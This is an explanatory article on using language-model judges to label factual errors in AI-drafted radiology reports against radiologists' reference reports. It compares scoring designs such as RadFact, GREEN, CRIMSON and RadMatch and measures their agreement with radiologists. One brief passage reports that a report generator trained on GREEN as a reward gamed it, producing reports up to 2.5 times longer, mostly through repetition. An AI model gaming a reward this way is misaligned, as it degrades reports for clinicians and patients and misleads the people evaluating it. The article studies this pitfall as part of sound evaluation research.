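# Using language models to label factual errors against reference reports: reliability, bias and limits

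## What is being labelled, and against what?

Labelling factual errors against a reference means using one AI model to check text written by another. The checking model is given the text and a trusted document, and it marks the statements that conflict with the document. Researchers use this method on legal answers, search results and clinical notes, but most of the evidence about its accuracy comes from radiology. Radiologists routinely write reports on scans, so the trusted documents already exist. Several research groups have also had radiologists mark errors by hand, so the model's labels can be compared with theirs.

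Take an invented chest X-ray. The radiologist wrote:

> Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal. New 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe; CT recommended.

An AI system looked at the same image and drafted:

> Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. The heart is mildly enlarged. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib.

(A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung; a pneumothorax is air in the same space.) The system that wrote the draft is the *generator*. The radiologist's report is the *reference*, the document that counts as true for the purposes of the comparison. The *judge* is the language model that compares the two and gives the labels. A *claim* is one checkable statement in the draft, and this draft has four of them. Labels by hand:

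| Claim in the draft | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | supported | same finding in the reference |
| No pneumothorax | supported | same finding in the reference |
| The heart is mildly enlarged | contradicted | the radiologist called the heart size normal |
| Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib | unsupported | the reference contains nothing about ribs |

The draft also has an *omission*, the nodule. A judge that checks only the claims in the draft will miss it, so the judge has to go through the reference as well. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduces RadFact, a scoring method based on this two-way check. RadFact's precision is the share of generated sentences that follow from the radiologist's report, and its recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that follow from the generated report. The invented draft would get 50%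 on both.

Studies differ in how they label the rib fracture, which the reference doesn't mention. RadFact has only two labels, so the fracture counts against the draft just as the enlarged heart does. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) assume that an abnormality the radiologist didn't mention was absent, so the fracture is an error. An extra normal statement, such as "no free air under the diaphragm", does not count as an error. The clinicians who labelled hospital summaries for *VeriFact* (2025) could choose Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, which let them separate claims that were contradicted from claims that were not mentioned. The same four-claim draft therefore contains one wrong claim or two, depending on the convention, and anyone comparing error rates across studies should check the convention first.

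Studies also grade errors by severity. A *clinically significant error* would change the patient's management or follow-up. Missing the nodule qualifies, since the patient would not get the CT scan. Whether the error about the mildly enlarged heart qualifies is arguable. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division when 50 doctors checked notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. In that study, 44% of the invented or distorted sentences were rated as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

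Significance also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. Corbière and colleagues give the example of a CT scan for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. A draft that leaves out "no pulmonary embolism" fails to answer the doctor's question, even though the missing sentence describes a normal finding.

### Three questions that sound alike

Labelling a factual error can mean checking whether a claim agrees with the reference, whether it follows from the source (whatever input the generator was given), or whether it is true of the patient. People switch between these checks without noticing, partly because the word "hallucination" is used for errors of all three kinds.

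Any of these answers can differ from the others. Suppose the rib fracture is plainly visible on the X-ray, but the radiologist left it out because it healed twenty years ago and no longer matters. Then the claim has no support in the reference, but it follows from the image and is true. Or suppose the radiologist wrote that the effusion was unchanged since Tuesday, and the generator produced the same words without having received Tuesday's image. Then the claim agrees with the reference and is true of the patient, but nothing in the generator's input supported it.

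A judge that is given only the reference can assess only whether a report agrees with it. In the usual radiology set-up the judge isn't given the image, and a more capable judge would still lack that information. How well agreement with the reference can stand in for truth depends on how good the references are. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray studies without knowing whether a radiologist or a model had written them. They found critical errors in 3.0% of the radiologists' reports and would have passed 84.5% of those reports unchanged. A radiologist's report is therefore a good but imperfect stand-in for the truth about a patient.

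When the source is itself a text, a judge can check each sentence against it directly. Asgari and colleagues' doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript of the consultation. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the source text behind each medical summary and had it label every summary sentence as supported or not. The rates from such labels are not directly comparable with rates against a reference. Asgari and colleagues found no evidence in the transcript for 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences. Bannur and colleagues found that only 52.9% of their generator's sentences on a public set of chest X-rays followed from the radiologist's report, so about 47% did not. Part of that gap is real, since reading an X-ray is harder than writing up a conversation, but part of it arises because a sentence can be missing from the radiologist's report and still be correct.

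*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction outside medicine. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and factuality as correctness against established knowledge. In its example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but is still a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

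The older technical terms do not help much here because their definitions vary. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source and an "extrinsic" one adds something that the source cannot confirm. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any inconsistency with the input, including unsupported content, and "extrinsic" for inconsistency with the training data. Someone classifying the rib fracture could therefore use either term. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are plainer, provided one also names the document.

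### Why models do the labelling

The main reason for using language models to label errors is the cost of experts' time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), reports that three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the 13,290 claims in *VeriFact*, or about seven minutes of clinician time per claim. In another study in the review, physicians took around ten minutes to evaluate one summary of a patient's records, while a language-model judge took 22 seconds. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 4.2 billion diagnostic imaging examinations are done worldwide each year. If AI drafted the reports for even a small share of these, any panel of radiologists would have too many to check. Asgari and colleagues organised what they believe is the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes, and called human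 annotation on this scale "expensive and unsustainable".

Automatic scoring is older than language-model judges, and each stage fixed a fault in the one before. The early scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that two texts share. *RadEval* (2025) explains that they suit radiology badly because they are insensitive to paraphrase and to clinical correctness. For example, "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is not enlarged" share nearly all their words, while "cardiomegaly", which means an enlarged heart, shares none with either. Researchers then began extracting clinical facts and comparing those. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes how the program CheXbert marks each of 14 standard observations in a report as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. The score measures how well the marks for two reports match, so it leaves out anything beyond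 those 14 observations.

Entailment classifiers, which don't use the list, read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier trained on existing medical sentence pairs was right on only 53.3% of radiology pairs. Adding 6,000 radiology pairs, which they had assembled using rules, to the training data raised that to 77.8%.

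Large language models removed most of the need for special training. Bannur and colleagues gave Llama 3 ten worked examples and had it decide which sentences followed from which. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, instructed GPT-4 to sort errors into six kinds:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not contain
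- a missing comparison

GPT-4 labelled 100,000 pairs of reports this way, and the researchers trained a smaller model on its labels. They tested the result on a public set of 200 pairs with error counts from six radiologists. This 500-to-one ratio is fairly typical of the field, where models label nearly everything and experts label a small sample used to judge how far to trust the models.

### How to measure agreement

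Suppose an expert and a judge both label the same 200 claims. The numbers are invented.

| | Expert: error | Expert: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: error** | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| **Judge: correct** | 6 | 171 | 177 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Taking the expert's labels as the truth, the table gives:

- *Prevalence*, the share of all claims that are errors: 20 of 200, or 10%. Bedi and colleagues' summaries ranged from 4.4% to 8.5% of sentences, by GPT-5's labels.
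- *Sensitivity*, the share of true errors that the judge labels as errors: 14 of 20, or 70%. Many papers call this recall.
- *False alarm rate*, the share of correct claims that the judge labels as errors: 9 of 180, or 5%.
- *Precision*, the share of the judge's error labels that are right: 14 of 23, or 61%.
- *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 0.65 here. It is high only when both are high.

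RadFact's "precision" and "recall" measure the generator's performance, taking the judge's labels as correct, whereas the figures above with the same names measure the judge's performance.

*Cohen's kappa* treats the two labellers alike and takes neither as the truth. It starts from the share of claims on which they agree, $p_o$, and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce if each labeller kept to their own overall rate of error labels but handed the labels out at random:

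$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge and the expert agree on 14 + 171 = 185 of the 200 claims in the table, so $p_o$ = 0.925. The judge labels 11.5% of claims as errors and the expert labels 10%. By chance, they would both choose "error" for 0.115 × 0.10 of the claims and both choose "correct" for 0.885 × 0.90 of them, which gives $p_e$ = 0.808. Kappa is then 0.117 / 0.192, or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

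Often there are no labels on single claims to compare. Instead, radiologists count the errors in each report, the judge gives each report a score, and the researcher compares the order of the reports by error count with their order by score. *Kendall's tau-b* measures how well the two orders match, using every possible pair of reports. A pair is concordant if the same report is better by both measures, and discordant if each measure favours a different report. With no ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Five reports make ten pairs, so if eight are concordant and two are discordant, tau is 0.6. The "b" version adjusts the divisor for ties, which are common when many reports have one error or none. It ranges from -1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order.

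Tau tends to be lower than the more familiar Pearson correlation. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong Pearson correlation of about 0.7 can correspond to a tau of about 0.5. All of these measures can also compare one expert with another, and this *inter-expert agreement* is the usual standard for evaluating a judge.

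### What people do with the labels

The least risky use of these labels is ranking report generators. Corbière and colleagues ran their judge over 23 generators and found that most of the CT generators left more significant errors than a fixed template that describes a normal scan regardless of the image. If the judge is somewhat wrong, a model is ranked a few places too high, and other researchers can check the ranking.

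Labels used to monitor a system already in use can affect patients more directly. Asgari and colleagues suggest that judges could screen the output while clinicians inspect a sample. The kinds of error that the judge tends to miss would then be visible only in that sample.

When the labels are used as a training reward, they shape what the generator writes. Miura and colleagues rewarded their generator for statements consistent with the reference, and its reports became more complete and more consistent. But a generator trained this way will also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Corbière and colleagues describe a project that used GREEN as the reward and got reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

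Label accuracy matters most when the labels determine which text a clinician will check. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5's labels to set the score at which a summary sentence gets a warning flag, so the labels affect which sentences reach the reader without one.

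## How does a judge compare a text with its reference, step by step?

A judge has to split both texts into claims, match the claims that concern the same thing, give a verdict on each matched pair and each unmatched claim, grade the errors and add them up. Some designs do all of this in one language model call, but RadMatch does it in separate stages and stores each result, so it is the easiest design to follow by hand.

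Take another invented chest X-ray. The patient has fallen off a ladder, and the radiologist wrote:

> Moderate bilateral pleural effusions. 12 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal.

The generator drafted:

> Small right and moderate left pleural effusions. 12 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. Heart size is normal. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib. No free air under the diaphragm.

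### Splitting and matching

In RadMatch's first stage, a language model lists the findings in each report without seeing the other report. Corbière and colleagues define a finding as the smallest unit of a report that can have a clinical consequence. For each finding, the model records whether it is normal or abnormal, its side of the body, any measurements, and any change since an earlier scan. The reference above has four findings. The draft has six, because its first sentence describes two effusions of different sizes.

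Much of the prompt for this stage covers how to split the text into findings. "No bowel perforation or ischemia" becomes two findings because these are different diagnoses, while acute fractures of the fourth to seventh ribs count as one. The split affects the score because one mistake can count three times if the model divides a single clinical judgment into three findings.

The model also puts each finding into one of four significance tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine. Corbière and colleagues adapted the tiers from American College of Radiology guidance on how quickly a finding needs action. The tier depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. "No pneumothorax" is routine on a screening X-ray but critical after a fall, because the doctor needs to rule out a collapsed lung. The effusions and the nodules are notable. The heart size, the healed fracture and the sentence about free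 air are routine.

In the second stage, a single model call compares the two lists and groups findings about the same thing, even if they disagree. The model groups the radiologist's bilateral effusions with both of the draft's effusions. It also pairs the two nodules, although they are on opposite sides, because the draft has no right-sided nodule that would fit better. If the model had left them unpaired, one wrong word would have counted as two errors, a missed nodule and an invented one. It would pair "moderate pulmonary edema" with "no pulmonary edema" for the same reason. But it pairs a denial only with the finding the denial names, so it would not pair "no bowel obstruction" with colitis.

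Three findings are left over: the radiologist's "no pneumothorax", and the draft's rib fracture and free-air statement.

A program then checks that every finding is either matched or listed as unmatched, and that the model has not invented any findings. If the check fails, the model gets up to two more tries. If the last try also fails, the program keeps the valid matches and treats the remaining findings as unmatched. A medically absurd match can still pass, because the program does not check whether matches make medical sense.

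### Verdicts, severity and the total

The third stage compares the findings in each match on ten attributes:

- status (normal or abnormal)
- location
- laterality (the side of the body)
- extent
- grade
- appearance
- diagnosis
- certainty
- comparison with an earlier scan
- measurement

Fixed rules compare status and laterality. The language model grades the six attributes that require reading free text, and the rules and model together handle comparisons and measurements. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor otherwise. The model must write down its reason before giving the grade.

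Under the rule, the judge considers the draft's two effusions together. They cover both sides, so they match the reference's bilateral effusions. A right-sided effusion alone would normally be a major laterality error. The only remaining difference in the effusions is that the right one is small in the draft and moderate in the reference, which is minor because it is one step on the scale. The nodule is on the wrong side, which is a major error.

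| Reference | Draft | Verdict | Tier | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bilateral pleural effusions | Small right effusion; moderate left effusion | partial | notable | no error |
| 12 mm nodule, right upper lobe | 12 mm nodule, left upper lobe | incorrect | notable | significant error |
| No pneumothorax | – | missing | critical | significant error |
| Heart size is normal | Heart size is normal | correct | routine | no error |
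| – | Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib | unsupported | routine | insignificant error |
| – | No free air under the diaphragm | extra normal statement | routine | no error |

Every tier except routine counts as significant, so the draft has three errors, two of them significant. When two matched findings have different tiers, the error takes the higher one. For example, "no pulmonary edema" is usually a routine statement, but it is an urgent error if the reference reports an urgent pulmonary edema.

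### The same pair in three other designs

GREEN uses one call. The prompt gives the judge both reports and has it count the errors in six categories, separately for clinically significant and insignificant errors, and then count the matched findings. A program extracts the numbers and computes

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

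The score is 0 if nothing matches, and insignificant errors do not affect it. Suppose the judge counts the effusions as one match and the heart as another, and rates the swapped nodule and the missing "no pneumothorax" as significant errors. The score is then 2/4, or 0.5. If it counts the two effusions separately, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The prompt in Ostmeier and colleagues does not specify which count is right. It also has no field for the reason for the scan, so the judge would have no information about the fall and might rate the missing statement as insignificant. One instruction limits the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports, although false and missing findings are two of the six error categories.

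Because the GREEN score has matches in its numerator, repeating text can raise a draft's score. When Corbière and colleagues duplicated the text of 200 drafts, the average GREEN score rose by 0.08. RadMatch's average error count rose by only 0.02, since a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again.

RadFact checks the draft and the reference against each other in both directions, but it doesn't categorize errors or grade their severity. In a strict check of the example, only the draft's statements about the left effusion and the heart size follow from the reference, so precision is 2 out of 6. Only the reference's statement about heart size follows from the draft, so recall is 1 out of 4. The swapped nodule lowers both figures. A reader who saw only the labels couldn't tell this draft from one that had missed a nodule on the right and invented another on the left.

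*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on severity. Its judge, GPT-5.2, receives the two reports, the patient's age and the reason for the scan, and extracts only abnormal findings. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, a non-urgent finding that changes management has 0.5, one that is merely worth documenting has 0.25, and an expected or benign one has 0. Calcification of the aorta is benign in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

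The judge checks matched findings for eight kinds of attribute error, such as a wrong side or an overconfident diagnosis. Each significant attribute error adds a penalty of 0.5. A matched finding with weight $w$ and total penalty $E$ earns

$$w \cdot \frac{w}{w + E}$$

The score is the sum of these credits, minus the weights of the false findings, divided by the total weight of the reference's findings. In the example, the effusions and the nodule each weigh 0.5, so the reference's total weight is 1. The effusions get the full 0.5 if the judge treats them as one finding and considers the difference in size negligible. The nodule on the wrong side gets 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.25. The false rib fracture subtracts 0.25 if the judge considers it worth documenting. The draft then scores 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5.

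With this formula, more urgent findings keep more of their credit. An urgent finding with one significant attribute error keeps two thirds, while a finding of weight 0.25 with the same error keeps one third. Baharoon and colleagues reason that an imprecise description of something important still draws the radiologist's attention to it.

A score of 0 means the draft is no more useful than a standard normal report that a radiologist would have to edit. Drafts with more weighted errors than correct findings get negative scores, which approach −1 but never reach it. A draft that includes one false urgent finding on a normal X-ray gets −0.5.

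CRIMSON excludes normal findings, so it does not penalize the draft for omitting "no pneumothorax", even though the patient had just fallen off a ladder. RadMatch rates the same omission as the draft's worst error.

### When the reference is a whole patient record

These designs give the judge the entire reference, which is practical for a radiology report of a page or less. *VeriFact* checks claims against a patient's electronic health record, which may contain years of notes, so it first retrieves the passages relevant to each claim. The judge then compares the claim with only those passages.

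This makes the labels depend on the search as well as on the judge. "Not Addressed" now means that the retrieved passages do not settle the claim. If a summary correctly lists a penicillin allergy but the search misses the one note that records it, even a better judge will find no support for the claim. A claim can also look well supported when it is wrong, if the search retrieves an old note that supports it but misses a newer note that corrects it.

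### What silence means

RadMatch treats a finding that the reference report doesn't mention as absent, which fits the way radiologists write. They generally report the abnormalities they see and leave out many normal observations. A report that mentions neither the ribs nor free air therefore implies that the ribs are normal and that there is no free air. The draft's rib fracture conflicts with that report, but its statement that there is no free air agrees with it.

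When the draft omits something the reference states, the judge uses the statement's tier to decide whether the omission is an error. A draft can leave out a routine normal statement without penalty, since that is a matter of house style, but leaving out "no pneumothorax" after a fall is an error because the doctor needs that answer.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, use a different rule. Their judge, a model named Jev, returns three probabilities for each claim: that the other report supports it ($p_s$), contradicts it ($p_c$) or does not address it ($p_u$). The error score is

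$$\sum_{\text{draft claims}} (p_c + p_u) + \sum_{\text{reference claims}} p_u$$

An extra normal statement thus adds about as much to the error total as an extra disease. The second sum omits contradictions so that a direct conflict, such as "effusion" against "no effusion", counts only once. The swapped nodule is harder to classify because a report of a nodule on the right does not strictly deny one on the left. If Jev classifies each nodule as unaddressed by the other report, the swap counts as nearly two errors; if it classifies them as contradictory, the swap counts as about one.

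| Design | Extra abnormality: healed rib fracture | Extra normal statement: no free air | Omitted normal statement: no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | false finding; the judge decides whether it is significant | no rule in the prompt | missing finding; the judge decides whether it is significant |
| RadFact | lowers precision | lowers precision | lowers recall |
| CRIMSON | false finding, weight 0.25 or 0 | ignored | ignored |
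| RadMatch | insignificant error | no error | significant error |
| Huang and colleagues | adds to the error score | adds to the error score | adds to the error score |

The "Not Addressed" label in *VeriFact* lets the people who use the labels decide later whether unmentioned claims are errors.

The scoring rule affects conclusions about generators. Corbière and colleagues compared CT report generators with a fixed normal template, testing 41 combinations of generator and dataset. When a significant claim that the reference contradicted or didn't support was penalized as heavily as a missed finding, 2 of the 41 combinations beat the template. When the penalty was a quarter as large, 13 did.

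A generator can also score lower because the radiologists at one hospital write shorter reference reports. Bannur and colleagues got a RadFact precision above 70% for their generator on one dataset and 56% on another, and they suggest that shorter reference reports in the second may explain the lower figure.

Treating an unmentioned finding as absent seems the best default for radiology, given how radiologists write. It is less convincing for a hospital record, where a family history may go unmentioned simply because nobody asked.

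### Claims that are partly right

The draft has a small right effusion where the reference has a moderate one. RadFact has no label for a partial match, so the judge must answer yes or no. If it answers yes despite the difference in size, precision rises from 2/6 to 3/6 and recall from 1/4 to 2/4. When a generator marks each finding with a box on the image, RadFact also applies a yes-or-no cut-off to location, which counts as correct if at least half of the marked area falls inside the reference's boxes for the supporting findings.

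GREEN gives no partial credit for a finding either. In a sample response from Ostmeier and colleagues, the reference describes faint infiltrates in the "upper middle right field" of the lung, and the draft describes subpleural ones in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 counted this as a significant location error and left the infiltrates out of the matched findings, so the draft scored 0.75, with 3 matches and 1 error. GPT-4 did not mention the change from "faint" to "subpleural". CRIMSON's rules treat a difference in position within the same lobe, such as "apical" versus "lateral", as negligible.

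RadMatch has a "partial" verdict, but a partial match doesn't count as an error. Whether a difference counts as an error depends on whether it is minor or major, which the prompt defines in detail. For example, replacing "rib fracture" with "possible rib fracture" is a major difference because the two are at least two steps apart on a scale of certainty. If the reference finding is critical, any difference in hedging makes the match incorrect.

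Two written rules can still lead to different labels for the same error. Suppose the reference gives a nodule's size as 12 mm and the draft gives it as 9 mm. CRIMSON treats a difference of up to 4 mm as negligible for nodules of 6 mm or more, so the draft gets full credit. RadMatch treats a difference of more than 20% and at least 2 mm as major for a nodule, so the same difference counts as a significant error. Radiologists helped to develop both methods.

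Huang and colleagues avoid the cut-off by adding up probabilities. If Jev gives the small effusion a 60% chance of being supported, that finding adds about 0.4 to the draft's error count. This works for ranking reports, but labelling a particular sentence as right or wrong still requires a cut-off.

### One call or several?

Corbière and colleagues tested whether the stages make the scores more accurate. They gave their usual judge, the open model Gemma 4 31B, both reports in one call and had it return only the number of clinically significant errors. They used Kendall's tau-b to compare these counts and RadMatch's counts with radiologists' counts.

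| Test set | Radiologists' count | Single call | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, 200 chest X-ray drafts | all errors | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadEvalExpert, 624 chest X-ray drafts | significant errors | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RadPref, 200 chest X-ray drafts | all errors | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, 300 CT drafts | significant errors | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, 300 CT drafts | all errors | 0.66 | 0.53 |

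The single call did about as well on most of these measures, and clearly better on all errors in the CT reports. Other groups have also found that simpler set-ups work well. Huang and colleagues got nearly the same agreement with one question per claim as with seven. Bologna and colleagues had the judge give an overall score as well as error counts, and this score agreed better with radiologists than one calculated from the counts with GREEN's formula.

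The single call's success on the CT reports is odd, though, because the model was prompted to count only significant errors. It found an average of 2.40 per report, while the radiologists found 2.64 errors of any kind and only 0.77 significant ones, so the word "significant" seems to have had little effect on its count. That count followed the radiologists' insignificant errors (0.46) as closely as their significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's count of significant errors averaged 1.15 and separated the two kinds much better, at 0.45 for significant errors and 0.17 for insignificant ones. On RadEvalExpert, however, the single call came closer to the radiologists' average of 3.94 significant errors per report, finding 3.43 where RadMatch found 2.18.

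The main benefit of the stages is a record that people can audit. In one CT study, RadMatch counted four significant errors against a generator. The record shows that one of them was a catheter that the generator described but the reference did not mention. A radiologist who thinks the catheter was there, which is plausible in a patient on a breathing tube, can overrule that error and keep the other three. This would not be possible with only the total. GREEN's output is somewhere in between, since it describes each error in words but does not link it to a particular sentence.

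The record also lets people find out which stage went wrong. Corbière and colleagues examined the 20 ReXVal drafts on which RadMatch's count of significant errors, this time with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, differed most from the radiologists' average. A language model read the stored decisions and named the main cause for each draft:

| Main cause | Drafts |
|---|---|
| **Too many errors counted** | **11** |
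| Graded a difference as major that radiologists did not consider significant | 5 |
| Split one clinical judgment into several findings | 4 |
| Assigned the wrong significance tier | 2 |
| **Too few errors counted** | **9** |
| Graded a significant difference as minor | 4 |
| Accepted a wrong description as a partial match | 3 |
| Assigned the wrong significance tier | 2 |

These causes need different fixes. Splitting errors, for instance, may require a change to the extraction prompt, and wrong grades a change to the rules or worked examples in the last stage.

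On two consumer graphics cards, RadMatch takes 7 to 13 seconds to compare a pair of chest X-ray reports and about 50 seconds for a pair of CT reports, if it handles one pair at a time. The stages need a judge that can follow a strict format. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, often failed the matching check, which left many findings unmatched. It counted about 11 errors per CT report, while the seven larger judges counted between 2.2 and 2.9.

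## How closely do the labels match those of radiologists?

Most of the evidence comes from four test sets in which radiologists counted the errors in each draft. Researchers can therefore check how closely the ranking from a judge's scores matches the ranking from the radiologists' counts. The drafts come from very different sources, which affects how much a good result means.

### The four test sets

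ReXVal is the oldest and most widely used of these datasets. It has 50 chest X-ray reports with four drafts each, and six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 drafts. The drafts are real reports on other patients, not AI output, chosen because they scored high for similarity to the reference on automatic metrics such as BLEU. A typical error is therefore a finding from another patient's report.

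RadEvalExpert, which *RadEval* introduced, is the only one of the four in which every draft is real generator output. Its 624 drafts come from three generators and cover 208 chest X-ray studies. The drafts are poor, averaging 4.67 errors each, compared with 1.64 in ReXVal. *RadEval* gives no figure for how well the radiologists agreed with each other.

RadPref has 100 chest X-ray reference reports with two drafts each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every draft from 1 to 5 and listed its errors. Baharoon and colleagues, who built the set, describe the drafts as a mixture of generator output, other patients' reports and reports edited by a language model. But according to Corbière and colleagues, every pair in the released data has one draft by the generator MedGemma and one by a GPT model.

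MetricEval-BodyCT is the only one of the four sets that covers CT. Corbière and colleagues, who also made RadMatch, built it from 100 reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each report three times, inserting up to seven errors each time. Two of four radiologists read each of the 300 drafts without knowing what the model had inserted. Over 600 readings, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were invented findings, 14% were wrong degrees of certainty and 9% were omissions. The team had intended every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant.

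According to RadMatch's own labels, the CT drafts convey 90% of the critical and urgent findings in their references, since they are edited copies. The ReXVal drafts convey 42% and the RadEvalExpert drafts 20%.

### The results

The table gives Kendall's tau-b between each method's scores and the radiologists' error counts, as Corbière and colleagues report them. RadMatch used its usual judge, Gemma 4 31B. The last two rows show the word-overlap score BLEU and the number of words in the draft for comparison.

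| | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant | RadPref, significant | RadPref, all errors | Body CT, significant | Body CT, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not reported | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
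| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word count | 0.59 | 0.24 | – | 0.21 | – | 0.02 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.79 would mean that the two measures ordered about 90% of all pairs of drafts the same way. A tau of 0.40 would mean about 70%, and random guessing would average 50%.

RadMatch has the highest agreement with radiologists of the published methods in every column. On ReXVal, it agrees with radiologists about as well as they agree with each other. On RadPref, its agreement with them is lower than their agreement with each other, by 0.11 for all errors and 0.14 for significant ones.

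RadMatch's developers ran these tests themselves, but an outside test offers some confirmation. Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch with a different judge, Qwen3.8 27B, on 200 of the RadEvalExpert drafts and got 0.485 for significant errors, against 0.186 for RadFact. On RadEvalX, a separate set of 100 generated chest X-ray reports, RadMatch got 0.491 and RadFact 0.398. That check covers only chest X-rays. Outside testing matters because a method's results can drop on other people's data. Bologna and colleagues ran CRIMSON with three different judges on the part of RadEvalExpert that covers the findings sections, and on RaTE-Eval, which spans nine types of imaging. CRIMSON scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and trailed GREEN every time.

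Part of RadMatch's lead over GREEN comes from the form of the score. RadMatch outputs an error count, and the radiologists' labels are also error counts, but GREEN turns the errors it finds into a ratio. Baharoon and colleagues tested both GREEN's ratio and its raw error count on the four groups of ReXVal drafts. The ratio had a tau of 0.62 to 0.70 with the number of significant errors, while the raw count had 0.71 to 0.80. RadMatch gets 0.73 to 0.77 on the same groups, so on this set the two models' raw counts match the radiologists' counts about equally well.

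Bologna and colleagues found the same pattern on the RadEvalExpert findings sections, where GREEN's prompt with GPT-4.1 mini had a tau of 0.33 when scored as a ratio and 0.56 when scored as a count. On RaTE-Eval, where radiologists gave each draft an overall mark from 0 to 5, the ratio did better, with 0.42 against 0.20 for the count. A method can therefore find errors well and still have a low tau in the table, because its score measures something other than the number of errors.

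### How much of the agreement is length?

Longer reports have more room for errors, so length alone partly predicts the error count. On ReXVal, word count matches radiologists' judgments slightly better than RadFact does, and on RadEvalExpert it does as well as CRIMSON.

Huang and colleagues examined this effect in their own judge, Jev, which costs less than three US cents per 100 pairs of reports, not counting the local model that splits the reports into claims. Jev scored 0.573 for all errors on RadEvalX and 0.398 on RadEvalExpert. Counting the findings in the two reports, without checking any of them, scored 0.288 and 0.261. Jev's judgments clearly add something, but a method that can't tell a true claim from a false one still gets half to two thirds of Jev's score.

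Comparing only drafts written for the same scan reduces the problem. The reference and the difficulty of the case then stay the same, though the drafts can still vary in length. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with ReXVal. BLEU picked the better of two drafts for the same X-ray only 45% of the time, no better than chance. When the drafts could come from different X-rays, it picked the better one 71% of the time.

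RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON for significant errors on RadEvalExpert also shrinks under this test, from 0.27 to 0.10. On a sample of 69 same-scan pairs, Huang and colleagues found Jev ahead of RadMatch for all errors, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

The right comparison depends on the use. Someone choosing between two generators needs to know which of two drafts for the same scan is better. Someone deciding which reports a radiologist should check first compares reports on different patients, and in that case a long report can legitimately rank as riskier.

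### Why matching the experts on CT is weak evidence

On significant CT errors, agreement between RadMatch and the radiologists is 0.45, compared with 0.40 among the radiologists themselves. This difference alone doesn't show that the judge is better than the radiologists.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this is too quick. Suppose that each draft has a true number of significant errors, and that any one radiologist's count has a correlation of 0.7 with it. If the radiologists make their mistakes independently, their counts will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A judge that is exactly as unreliable as one radiologist will also correlate with each of them at 0.49, and will seem to have reached "expert level". A perfect judge would get 0.7. (These are ordinary correlations. The numbers for tau would be different, but the logic is the same.)

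Matching the inter-expert figure therefore shows only that a judge is about as reliable as a single radiologist. That is a high standard on ReXVal, where the radiologists agree at 0.81, but a much lower one on significant CT errors, because one radiologist's count poorly predicts another's.

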